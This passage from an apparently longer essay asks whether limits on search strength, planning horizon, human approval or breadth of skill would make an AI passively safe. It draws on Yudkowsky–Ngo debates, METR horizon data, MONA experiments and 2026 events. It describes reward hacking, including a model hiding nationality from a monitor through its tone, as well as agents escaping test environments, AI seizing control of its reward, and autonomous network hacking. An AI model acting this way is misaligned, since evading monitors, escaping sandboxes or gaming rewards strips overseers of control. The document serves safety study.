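The strength of a search is often a setting that anyone running the system can change. In the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky told Ngo that he doubted AGI would look exactly like GPT-3, because nobody could just run GPT-3 at a greater search depth. They could do that with MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays games by looking ahead through possible moves. He expected that the fatal system "can get more dangerous when you turn up a dial on it".

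Yudkowsky's list of tactics for performing a pivotal act with as little danger as possible included limiting some internal parameter, raising it slowly, and stopping as soon as the system could solve the problem. He didn't think such tactics would make the act safe, even in combination.

Users can now adjust the strength of a language model's search too, by letting it reason at length before it answers or by having it produce many answers and keeping the best. Both methods take more inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model rather than train it. GPT-3 was arguably more like MuZero than Yudkowsky suggested, since Gao and colleagues' best-of-*n* experiments could crudely adjust the search strength of models in the GPT-3 family by changing *n*, the number of answers produced. They could raise *n* to 60,000, but they had no score that stayed reliable at that setting.

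More inference compute doesn't always improve results. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that when models reasoned for longer, they stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests but got worse at some tasks designed to bring out such failures. A developer therefore can't determine a system's optimization power from the amount of compute it uses alone.

Plain sampling is also an inefficient way to search. Doubling the number of samples adds only about one bit, so 20 bits takes about a million plans and 40 bits about a trillion. This naturally limits what careless users and thieves can do. Someone who stole a model and drew a thousand times as many samples as its owner would gain about 10 bits. But a search that abandons unpromising plans early can reach the same plans with far less computing power. Training a model on the best results of its own searches goes further, because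 plans that were rare become typical and the next search starts from them. The model's ordinary plans are then no longer the ones people would propose, and any earlier estimate of how often ordinary plans are catastrophic is out of date.

A developer who relies on a weak search for passive safety would therefore have to show that the model is harmless even with the best search method anyone could attach to it, at the highest setting anyone could afford to run.

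### Keeping the limit in place

The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trustworthy one would come from. A distribution based on people's plans would include fraud and violence. A quantilizer can tolerate a few such plans, because a random pick will probably miss them, but it cannot tolerate many, especially if they are also the effective ones. Picking from the top fraction offers no protection without a good base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) has results on power-seeking that cover quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, in which every option is equally likely.

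A limited AI might also build an unlimited one. If an AI accepts any plan whose expected score passes some threshold, a plan to build a maximizer and leave the job to it would very likely pass. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would avoid this plan if the plan were very improbable under the base distribution. That might hold for a base distribution of plans by doctors or engineers, but training a stronger model is a very common plan at an AI company. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to give its successors the same limit.

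People might remove the limit. Lowering *q* seems to improve performance while the risk grows, and *Embedded Agency* warns that the eventual failure may be sudden. A company that sees only the improvement will be tempted to keep lowering *q*, and its competitors don't have to accept the limit at all. That would matter less if the limited system could end the acute risk period before competitors built something dangerous. A developer whose quantilizer fell a few bits short could lower *q* to make up the difference, but each extra bit would double the bound on the harm.

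## Do short planning horizons and human approval make an AI safe?

A developer can limit how long an AI keeps working, or how much it does without a person's consent, and leave its search at full strength. Neither limit makes the AI worse at thinking in the short run, so both seem to offer safety with little loss of ability. An AI that forgets its plans within a week could hardly manage a takeover that needs a year, and an AI that can act only through a cautious human might not manage one either.

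### Ngo's forgetful scientist

In the 2021 dialogue, Ngo imagined an AI trained to run scientific experiments over a few hours or days. It is very good at understanding the data and finding patterns in it, but if it runs for a week or a month, it forgets what it is doing, much as GPT-3 lost track of a long text. He reasoned that long-term memory is a specific skill, which a system may never acquire if nobody trains it. Developers could impose the limit by hand, but he expected that they could also get it automatically by training agents in environments where a long attention span brings no benefit.

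Yudkowsky treated this as a sensible precaution. His tactics for reducing danger already included limiting a model's attention window, the amount of recent material it can draw on at once. He said "you could maybe get away with that, some of the time", depending on how much superintelligence was at work elsewhere.

The window could fail by leaking, which happens when something still inside it depends on an event that has dropped out. For example, the scientist might find a half-finished design in its own laboratory notes and work out what it had been planning. Developers now create this leak on purpose by giving agents files for keeping notes from one session to the next.

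An AI might also be able to plan over longer periods than it trained on. Yudkowsky recalled that Transformer-XL, an earlier language model, had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then worked on stretches of about 4,000. Ngo didn't find this tenfold increase surprising. Yudkowsky said that after seeing it he wouldn't be surprised by a hundredfold increase either, and Ngo assumed that one would happen eventually. For an AI scientist trained on three-day experiments, a tenfold increase might mean staying coherent for a month, and a hundredfold increase for most of a year.

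To get a large result out of the scientist, people have to divide a long project into pieces that each take a few days. Even if the limit on its planning horizon holds, a harmful project can be divided the same way, as long as something carries the plan from one piece to the next. The limit therefore helps most when only people carry information between sessions, because they then have a chance to notice that the pieces add up to something harmful.

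### How long a task can AI systems finish?

The best-known measure of how close real systems are to Ngo's scientist is METR's time horizon, which dates from March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs an AI on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

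chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time the task takes a human expert and *β* reflects how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*, the length of task at which the AI succeeds half the time.

Success half the time is a low bar. If *β* is 1, an AI with a 12-hour horizon will succeed at least 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to three hours, and at least 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about seven minutes. METR also publishes 80 per cent horizons, but not 99 per cent horizons, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

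| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision with 228 tasks. METR found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time is 131 days when measured from 2023 and 89 days when measured from 2024. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January, Cotra had predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, but by March that forecast looked much too conservative to her.

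At those two faster rates, a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 would grow past a 40-hour working week between July and September, and past a working month in the first half of 2027. Ngo's scientist, which is coherent for a week but not for a month, would then be the state of the art for only six to nine months. A careful developer could stop at that system, but would have to use it to end the acute risk period before a rival built one with a longer horizon.

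The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human times through the calculation. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

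In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated the measure for METR, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that judgment lags behind. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 have risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress continues on tasks with checkable answers, where METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1.

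Ordinary work seems to be harder for AI systems than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For September, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes. When Naam matched the models, the gap was still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. Critics have suggested that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would make the internal horizons look too short.

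Current systems' planning horizons are either well short of that of Ngo's scientist or close to it, depending on the tasks tested. A cautious assessment of passive safety assumes the longest horizon that any test supports, because a harmful project might involve tasks the AI is good at, while a cautious assessment of usefulness assumes the shortest. These two horizons differ by a factor of thirty or more, which makes it very hard to argue that one system's horizon makes it both safe and useful.

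### A long task is not a distant goal

METR explains that an AI's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI can work alone for 12 hours, as people often assume, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems don't build on each other. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

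The time horizon also doesn't measure how far ahead an AI's goals extend. A person can spend a month on a jigsaw puzzle wanting only to finish it, or take two minutes to set up a pension contribution for forty years from now. An AI could likewise finish a month's programming without any interest in what happens afterwards, or take one brief action for the sake of a distant outcome.

An AI that can't sustain long tasks may be unable to carry out a complicated takeover, and an AI whose goals all lie in the next hour may have no reason to attempt it.

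### The case for restricting long-term planners

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued against distant goals in "Regulating advanced artificial agents" (*Science*, April 2024). The article concerns long-term planning agents, which produce plans and prefer those they expect to serve a given goal better over a long period. The clearest examples come from reinforcement learning.

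Suppose such an AI wants as much reward as possible, and people can withhold the reward. A capable AI with long enough to benefit would then have an incentive to take control of the reward and keep people from interfering. To illustrate why the period matters, suppose that seizing control would cost the AI 30 days of reward and double its daily reward from then on. If the AI counts only the next *T* days, seizing control pays when

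2(*T* − 30) > *T*

which means when *T* is more than 60 days. An AI that looks a week ahead would leave its operators alone, while one that looks ten years ahead would not. But if the AI became able to seize control in an hour, it would profit after only two hours. A short horizon therefore protects people only while a takeover is slow, and the safe horizon shrinks as the AI becomes more capable.

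Cohen and his co-authors argue that safety tests can't settle whether a sufficiently capable long-term planner is safe. A test that gives it a real opportunity to escape human control is dangerous. If the test offers no such opportunity, the AI may recognise this and behave well until it has one. They conclude that governments should prohibit developers from building long-term planning agents above a certain capability, and should control the resources needed to build them, such as large amounts of computing power.

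The proposal leaves developers free to build capable systems that don't plan for the long term. It is less clear how a regulator would distinguish these from systems that do. An inspector can read the reward rule used in training, but a language model might also pick up long-term goals from its training text. The argument about incentives doesn't rule that out, because it covers only what training rewards.

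Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter had proposed a short-horizon alternative in "Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" (2020). Their AI answers questions for an operator in a sealed room, and an episode ends as soon as the operator opens the door. The AI maximizes only its reward within the episode, so it gains nothing from effects on the outside world. The operator can still leave with whatever they have learned from the AI. The design depends heavily on the sealed room, because without it even a short-sighted AI might increase its reward by interfering with something outside.

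### Rewarding one step at a time

A myopic AI, which considers only the immediate reward, would normally be bad at anything that takes preparation. In *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to restore foresight without the danger that comes with it. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

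Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximizes

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is the immediate reward, the later terms are future rewards, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. An early action can therefore be worth taking only because it makes a later trick possible. MONA removes the future terms and trains the agent to maximize

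*r*₀ + *A*

where *A* is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer may be a person or another model, but must not base the judgment on what actually happens after the action. All the foresight that training rewards then comes from the overseer. A strategy that would work but makes no sense to the overseer earns nothing extra.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three environments, using the same rewards for MONA and ordinary training. In a programming task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote test cases for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned rewards for valid, correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, then code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA model earned less reward, but its code did better on high-quality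 tests the researchers had held back.

In the loan task, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then make a decision from the rewritten version. A second model penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and the second model didn't detect it. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

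The remaining environment was a simple grid on which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the game once a block went in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera's view and push in both blocks, while MONA's agent pushed in only one. The researchers also varied the horizon here and added errors to the overseer's foresight. When the overseer's foresight was worse, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with large errors, they could still find a horizon long enough for the task but too short for the cheat. This is a very small-scale example of the gap between useful and dangerous that a weak pivotal act would need.

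The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen model make the decision and used its success as the approval score. The model in training soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen model through its tone. This is inconvenient for developers, because results are usually the most convincing evidence that a step was useful, and the easiest to get.

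MONA also lowers an agent's performance. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move, since an expert overseer would have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA can still exceed human performance, because it is often easier to recognise a good step than to think of one. For now they advise against using it, because today's systems do too little damage to justify the loss in performance.

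MONA would suit a pivotal plan that experts couldn't have put together themselves but whose every step they can recognise as good. It would rarely find a plan that depends on a step like AlphaGo's move.

MONA does not make an AI passively safe either. It removes one reason to pursue hidden long-term plans, but the AI may still understand such plans and may have goals from another part of its training. It can also cheat within a single step, for example by flattering its user or writing code that contains the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the AI has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. The method therefore depends on the overseer's judgment, which is also the weak point when a human has to approve an AI's actions.

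### The human as a relay

In Yudkowsky's example, a person retypes an AI's DNA sequence. This slows the AI down by a few minutes and leaves a record, but the person can't judge what they are passing on. People can therefore count as "in the loop" without being able to stop anything dangerous. In "AGI Ruin", his usual story of how an AI could kill everyone also depends on human help. Companies make proteins to order, and someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI mixes them.

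Point 3 of "AGI Ruin" lists several kinds of system whose developers would have to get alignment right on the first critical try. Some of them act with permission and some without, and human approval bears on each differently:

| What the AI is able to do | Where this leaves the human approver |
|---|---|
| Build nanotechnology, with explicit permission | Has said yes, and must be able to tell a safe design from a deadly one |
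| Build nanotechnology by getting onto the internet without permission and paying someone to assemble it | Never receives a request |
| Get onto the internet without permission and build a smarter AI on hacked computers | Never receives a request |
| Manipulate people, through any two-way channel, permitted or not | Is one of the people it can manipulate |
| Improve itself until it can do the second or fourth of these | Can object early, if every change requires consent |

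An approval rule covers only the actions that an AI submits for approval. Whether the AI can act without asking depends on the security of the computers around it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had gone beyond their test environments, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for a time. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises another MIT Technology Review article, the companies often didn't know that their agents had broken out. These cases show that a developer with an approval rule can't assume that every action will come up for approval, though they don't show that approval fails when an AI asks for it.

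Manipulation is a harder problem because better security doesn't solve it. Yudkowsky writes in point 10 that an AGI much smarter than people could probably escape just by producing outputs for them to look at. He doesn't say how much smarter it would have to be, and there must be some level below which a sceptical reader is safe. A chess engine can't persuade anyone of anything, and an AI that does only slightly better science than its reviewers might not be able to manipulate them, particularly if several of them read its work separately.

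### What approval is good for

Most agent failures are mistakes rather than attempts to take over the world. An agent misreads an instruction, deletes the wrong folder or emails the wrong customer, and a person who reviews the command first can often stop the mistake before it does damage. METR found that even Claude Mythos 5 occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. Waiting for approval also slows any harm under way, and investigators can use a log of requests to reconstruct what happened.

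Approval can help against an AI with bad goals too, if the attack takes several steps that look suspicious. Suppose a reviewer notices each such step with probability *c*, independently of the others. An attack with *k* suspicious steps then gets through unnoticed with probability

(1 − *c*)^*k*

With *c* at 90 per cent, one suspicious step gets through a tenth of the time, but all five steps of a five-step attack get through only once in 100,000 attempts. One refusal may end the attack, because it gives the developers a reason to shut the system down and examine its other actions. Even a fallible reviewer therefore deters an AI that knows this.

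The calculation optimistically assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent from step to step. If the reviewer doesn't understand the science, they may miss all five steps for the same reason, and the chance of failure stays near one in ten. An AI that can choose its steps will also tend to choose ones that look harmless, which brings *c* towards zero. Approval therefore works best where the reviewer knows at least roughly as much as the AI, or where the dangerous actions are few and easy to recognise, such as moving money or copying the model to another computer.

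Approving each command also takes a lot of human time. If each command took 30 seconds to check, an agent that issued 10,000 a day would keep more than ten people busy for a full working day. Users have mostly responded by checking less. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, experienced users relied on automatic approval more than beginners did. They still supervised the agent, but by watching it work and stepping in rather than by approving each command in advance. This is a reasonable way to write software, since a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. It gives much less protection against an action that nobody can undo, such as sending a DNA sequence to a laboratory.

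A project trying to end the acute risk period would face the same pressure more strongly. Such a project might hope to run human-level AIs very fast, like Arbital's scanned researchers, who run at ten thousand times normal speed. If each AI had to wait for a person after every thought, it would work little faster than people do. If a supervisor checked on each AI once an hour, every report would cover more than a year of continuous thinking at that speed. No supervisor could read a year's work in an hour, so they would have to approve it from a summary written by one of the AIs.

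## Can an AI be strong in one field and weak in the others?

Weakness in domain breadth is appealing because an AI that knew nothing about people could hardly manipulate the person who approves its work. People don't worry that a chess engine will persuade someone to release it, however well it plays. If developers could build an equally narrow system for a subject that would help end the acute risk period, they might not have to limit its search or planning horizon.

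### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky doubts that narrowness comes so easily. In point 8 of "AGI Ruin" he argues that the algorithms that training finds most easily for problems people want solved will also work on problems they don't want solved. In his example, a system that drives red cars well can also drive blue ones, even if it was never trained on them, because a car's colour has almost nothing to do with driving it. Developers might get a system that refuses to drive blue cars, but they would then be relying on its choices, whereas passive safety requires a system that is unable to drive them.

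Yudkowsky had used the same comparison in his 2021 dialogue with Ngo, where they argued about how closely different abilities are connected. He said that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars using abilities that evolved for other purposes. The economist Robin Hanson had told him in a 2008 debate that AI would need separate training in many specific domains. GPT-3 later generalised more widely, and with a simpler design, than even Yudkowsky had predicted in that debate.

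In the dialogue, Yudkowsky claimed only that skill in one field brings skill in others "by default". He accepted that a system could in principle drive red cars well and be unable to drive blue ones, but he thought that the first good red-car driver produced by gradient descent (the standard method of training neural networks) would probably drive both. When Ngo's summary left out the qualifier, Yudkowsky put it back, explaining that surviving may consist of doing hard things that don't happen by default. In Point 8 he says more bluntly that developers can't build a system that drives only red cars. If that were literally true, nobody should spend money on narrow AI. But a careful developer might still manage to build a narrow system if doing so is only difficult and there is time before a less careful developer builds something general.

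The comparison also assumes what Yudkowsky needs to show. Everyone agrees that driving a red car and driving a blue car take the same skill, but proving theorems and manipulating people may be more like driving a car and sailing a boat. Ngo pointed out that people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would expect any mind that sees to hear as well. He still thought people were more likely to make the opposite mistake about theorem proving and science, treating them as more separate from other abilities than they are. Neither bias is evidence of how separate two given skills are, so the question has to be argued one field at a time.

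### A machine that only proves theorems

Mathematics is the most promising field for a narrow AI. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the abc conjecture, a famous statement in number theory. Developers could then try to build "a shallow mind" that had memorised a vast number of simple proof patterns by practising against itself. It would never understand mathematics as deeply as people do, but its large memory and deep search might be enough to find the proof. Yudkowsky conceded that this was a plausible, though not certain, way to save the world.

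Yudkowsky used "shallow" to mean patterns that work only on problems much like those in training. He thought human mathematicians reuse deeper patterns that evolved for chipping handaxes and dealing with other people, and that an AI that learned mathematics this way might become good at handling tools and people too. Proving theorems also takes some pursuit of goals, since a mathematician sets out to prove smaller results on the way to a large one. He thought an outer search program like the one in AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, might guide the work toward such goals without being able to reflect on itself. In a later session, Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics is shallower than science. Ngo predicted that AI could do mathematics in much the way it plays Go, but Yudkowsky suspected that mathematics was not quite as shallow as Go.

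Yudkowsky objected to a theorem prover mainly because he knew of no pivotal act that consisted only of proofs. If somebody showed him one, he said, building the prover would immediately become the obvious line of research. It is hard to imagine a theorem whose proof would stop a rival laboratory from training a model. The nearest candidate is probably a theorem guaranteeing that some AI design is safe. But somebody would then have to show that a real system satisfies the theorem's assumptions, which isn't a mathematical task. LawZero has this difficulty with its own safety theorem. The developer would also have to stop everybody who preferred a different design from building it.

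### Why science is riskier than mathematics

Ngo had raised theorem proving because he saw it as a clear-cut case of solving scientific problems, with alignment as a particularly hard one. Yudkowsky thought science was much thornier, and between them they arrived at three differences:

- *Human judgment.* A computer can check a formal proof. People have to read a scientific result and decide whether they believe it, so training may reward an AI for being convincing as well as for being right.
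- *The real world.* A scientist makes up hypotheses about what caused the observations. An AI that does this has to model the real world, which also contains its operators and the AI.
- *Experiments.* To design an experiment, an AI has to search for a set-up whose results would distinguish one hypothesis from another. It is then planning actions for their effects on the world.

Ngo replied that modelling the world is a matter of degree. Some physics equations are barely distinguishable from mathematics problems, and Large Hadron Collider data is very different from what a person sees and hears while moving around. Yudkowsky answered that the underlying abilities matter more than the amount, a point he illustrated with mRNA vaccines.

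DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 shows how far an AI can get in science while avoiding most of this. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, a problem biologists had worked on for decades. It models very little about the world besides proteins. It doesn't design experiments, and researchers can check its predictions against shapes measured in a laboratory. Yudkowsky had expected superintelligences to solve protein folding, but admitted that he couldn't have said in 2008 that a system far less general than a human would do it by 2021.

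### An AI that designs only nanosystems

Yudkowsky thinks that nanotechnology could be the basis of a pivotal act, so an AI that was superhuman at designing nanosystems but hopeless at understanding people would be more useful than a theorem prover. He suggested that an AI might design nanosystems the way a beaver builds dams, with specialised abilities and no general capacity to learn new subjects, which would give it "a kind of passive safety". When asked whether anyone could build such an AI, he answered, "Perhaps, but not by default". He considered it one of the more plausible miracles that anyone could specify in advance, but he would not base a plan on it.

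He argued partly from evolution. Iron claws would be useful to many animals, but no species has evolved an instinct to find and smelt ore, and humans make iron only because they can learn almost anything. He granted that this is unreliable evidence about AI, since narrow programs can play chess even though no animal evolved to play it.

Yudkowsky's better reason is that designing nanomachines takes more than the kind of thinking that protein folding takes. If it didn't, he said, people could perhaps do it safely with AlphaFold 3, which would be just as safe as AlphaFold 2. But AlphaFold can't invent or use new concepts. To found a science of nanotechnology, a system would have to decide which questions to ask, find new ways to represent them, and throw away assumptions that had worked before. It would have to do this without a billion training examples, because real tests are expensive and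 accurate simulations are impossible. Yudkowsky asked why a system that could do all that wouldn't notice that the world contains humans, or notice itself.

Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but expected people to get more and more out of narrow systems, for example by training one to produce the simulations that another lacked. Yudkowsky answered that they wouldn't have enough data to train the simulator either. Ngo also suggested that early engines needed few deep principles, and Yudkowsky replied that this was historically false because engineers first had to understand quantities of heat. Ngo was closer to the truth here, since Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot founded the theory of heat engines. So deep theory isn't always necessary for an invention, but Newcomen could learn by tinkering with metal and steam,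 and that may not be possible with nanomachines.

Ngo also proposed estimating the danger by asking how much extra reward the AI would earn by starting to model humans, compared with getting better at nanoengineering. If the answer is almost none, there is little pressure in training to produce a manipulator. Yudkowsky replied that evolution never rewarded anybody for building nuclear power stations. It rewarded chipping handaxes and scheming against rivals, and people with the same genes turned out to be able to build power stations. This shows that an ability can appear without any reward for it. But humans were already selected for outwitting each other, and engineering followed. The feared AI would have to go from engineering to outwitting people, and human history offers no example of that.

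Another suggestion is to keep an AI narrow by withholding information from it. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought developers could hide enough about the physical world and human biology to make a takeover impossible, and use only the solutions they could test. The plan is definite, but hard to combine with training on a large part of the internet, which is how developers now make their strongest models. It also works less well for nanosystems than for mathematics, because the ignorance of human biology that prevents an AI from setting out to poison people also prevents it from recognizing that a machine it has designed is poisonous.

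### Ngo's ladder

Ngo asked how hard a task can be before the first AI that can do it is dangerous. He raised this in the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, where Raemon and Wentworth had argued that most working plans for curing cancer would be hostile. Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, in roughly ascending order of difficulty, and considered whether the argument still held for them.

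| Task | Ngo's view of the argument that the AI would be dangerous |
|---|---|
| Beat a chess grandmaster | Clearly fails |
| Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | Very likely fails |
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | Probably fails |
| Found a billion-dollar company | Open |
| Cure cancer | Open |
| Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Open |
| Take over the United States | Open |
| Solve the alignment problem | Open |
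| Take over the galaxy | Granted for the sake of argument |

The argument has the same structure in every row, so we can't use it alone to find where the danger begins. One commenter proposed that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably prove it, whereas running a company means dealing with customers and competitors. Another commenter added that a task's details matter too. A program that only trades shares might earn a billion dollars, but a firm that has to sell a real product in a crowded industry needs to outwit its rivals, and outwitting humans in general is not a big step from there. Ngo thought this all made sense except for where the line was drawn, and asked why the danger shouldn't begin with tasks half as tricky or ten times as tricky.

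He also explained that he was hoping for an AI with "a strong comparative disadvantage" at tasks like taking over the world, compared with tasks like doing science, rather than a strictly narrow AI. Any AI that does a lot of groundbreaking science will be broad by present standards. Humans have the reverse profile, since they have taken over the planet but haven't yet proved the Riemann hypothesis. Training aimed at science might produce minds lopsided in the other direction.

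Uneven ability is much more plausible than strict narrowness, but it protects people less. Suppose that a very able human scores 100 on two scales, one for science and one for taking over the world. A pivotal act requires 160 at science, and an AI becomes dangerous at 100 on takeover. The current model scores 100 at science and 60 at takeover, and each new generation adds 20 points at science and 10 at takeover. The third new generation then reaches 160 and 90, which makes it both useful and safe, and the fourth reaches 180 and 100, which is too dangerous. If each generation added 15 points at takeover instead, the model would already be at 105 when its science reached 160, and no generation would be both useful and safe. In both cases the AI is far worse at takeover than at science. Passive safety depends on the AI's absolute level at takeover, so the comparative disadvantage helps only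 if it keeps that level below the danger threshold until the AI can perform a pivotal act.

Ngo accepted that AI systems would eventually become general enough to take over the world quite easily, even if that wasn't what they were best at. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether this would happen before or after AI could first perform a pivotal act.

### The Riemann hypothesis falls

AI reached the third row of Ngo's table on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where a particular function equals zero, and it tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language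 in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which, like the Riemann hypothesis, is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that an AI also proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that month, and that human experts managed to unpack the proof.

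Claude is a large language model (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026), not a dedicated theorem prover, and people use models of that name to write letters and software. It is less clear which version Alpöge used, or how much extra training in mathematics it had received. He also did part of the work himself. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises his account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

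Ngo's guess about this row has held up. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Nothing like that happened. The result is also very close to Yudkowsky's bargain with the aliens, because the proof is machine-readable but so far almost unreadable for humans. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof would meet the terms of the bargain, but there are no aliens to trade with, so it has done nothing to end the acute risk period.

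Yudkowsky was nevertheless alarmed. He wrote that people had named this result in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and compared the news to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Uranium at that level won't make a practical bomb, but most of the enrichment work needed for one is done. His alarm is in slight tension with his view in 2021 that a shallow mind might prove a theorem only mildly beyond human reach. The two are consistent if the Riemann hypothesis was much more than mildly out of reach, or if he is worried because a general model proved it.

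The evidence on the first possibility is mixed. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. But another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, that others are still checking. If it is correct, humans were able to prove the theorem without AI. It is also not yet clear whether Claude's proof came from deep thought. Yudkowsky once tried to imagine a scientist who succeeds by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. The proof's 17 million lines of code might be the result of that kind of thinking, but they might equally contain a new idea that nobody has found yet.

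### Skill at breaking into networks

Hacking is much more relevant to taking over the world than number theory is. In one of Yudkowsky's disaster scenarios, an AI builds a smarter AI on hacked machines. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test of this skill on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. The network has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of OpenAI's general models, compromised it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

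GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions were favourable, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. These are good reasons to doubt that the public version could break into a well-guarded company, but they matter less for passive safety, because a safeguard that makes a model refuse to hack doesn't remove its ability to hack.

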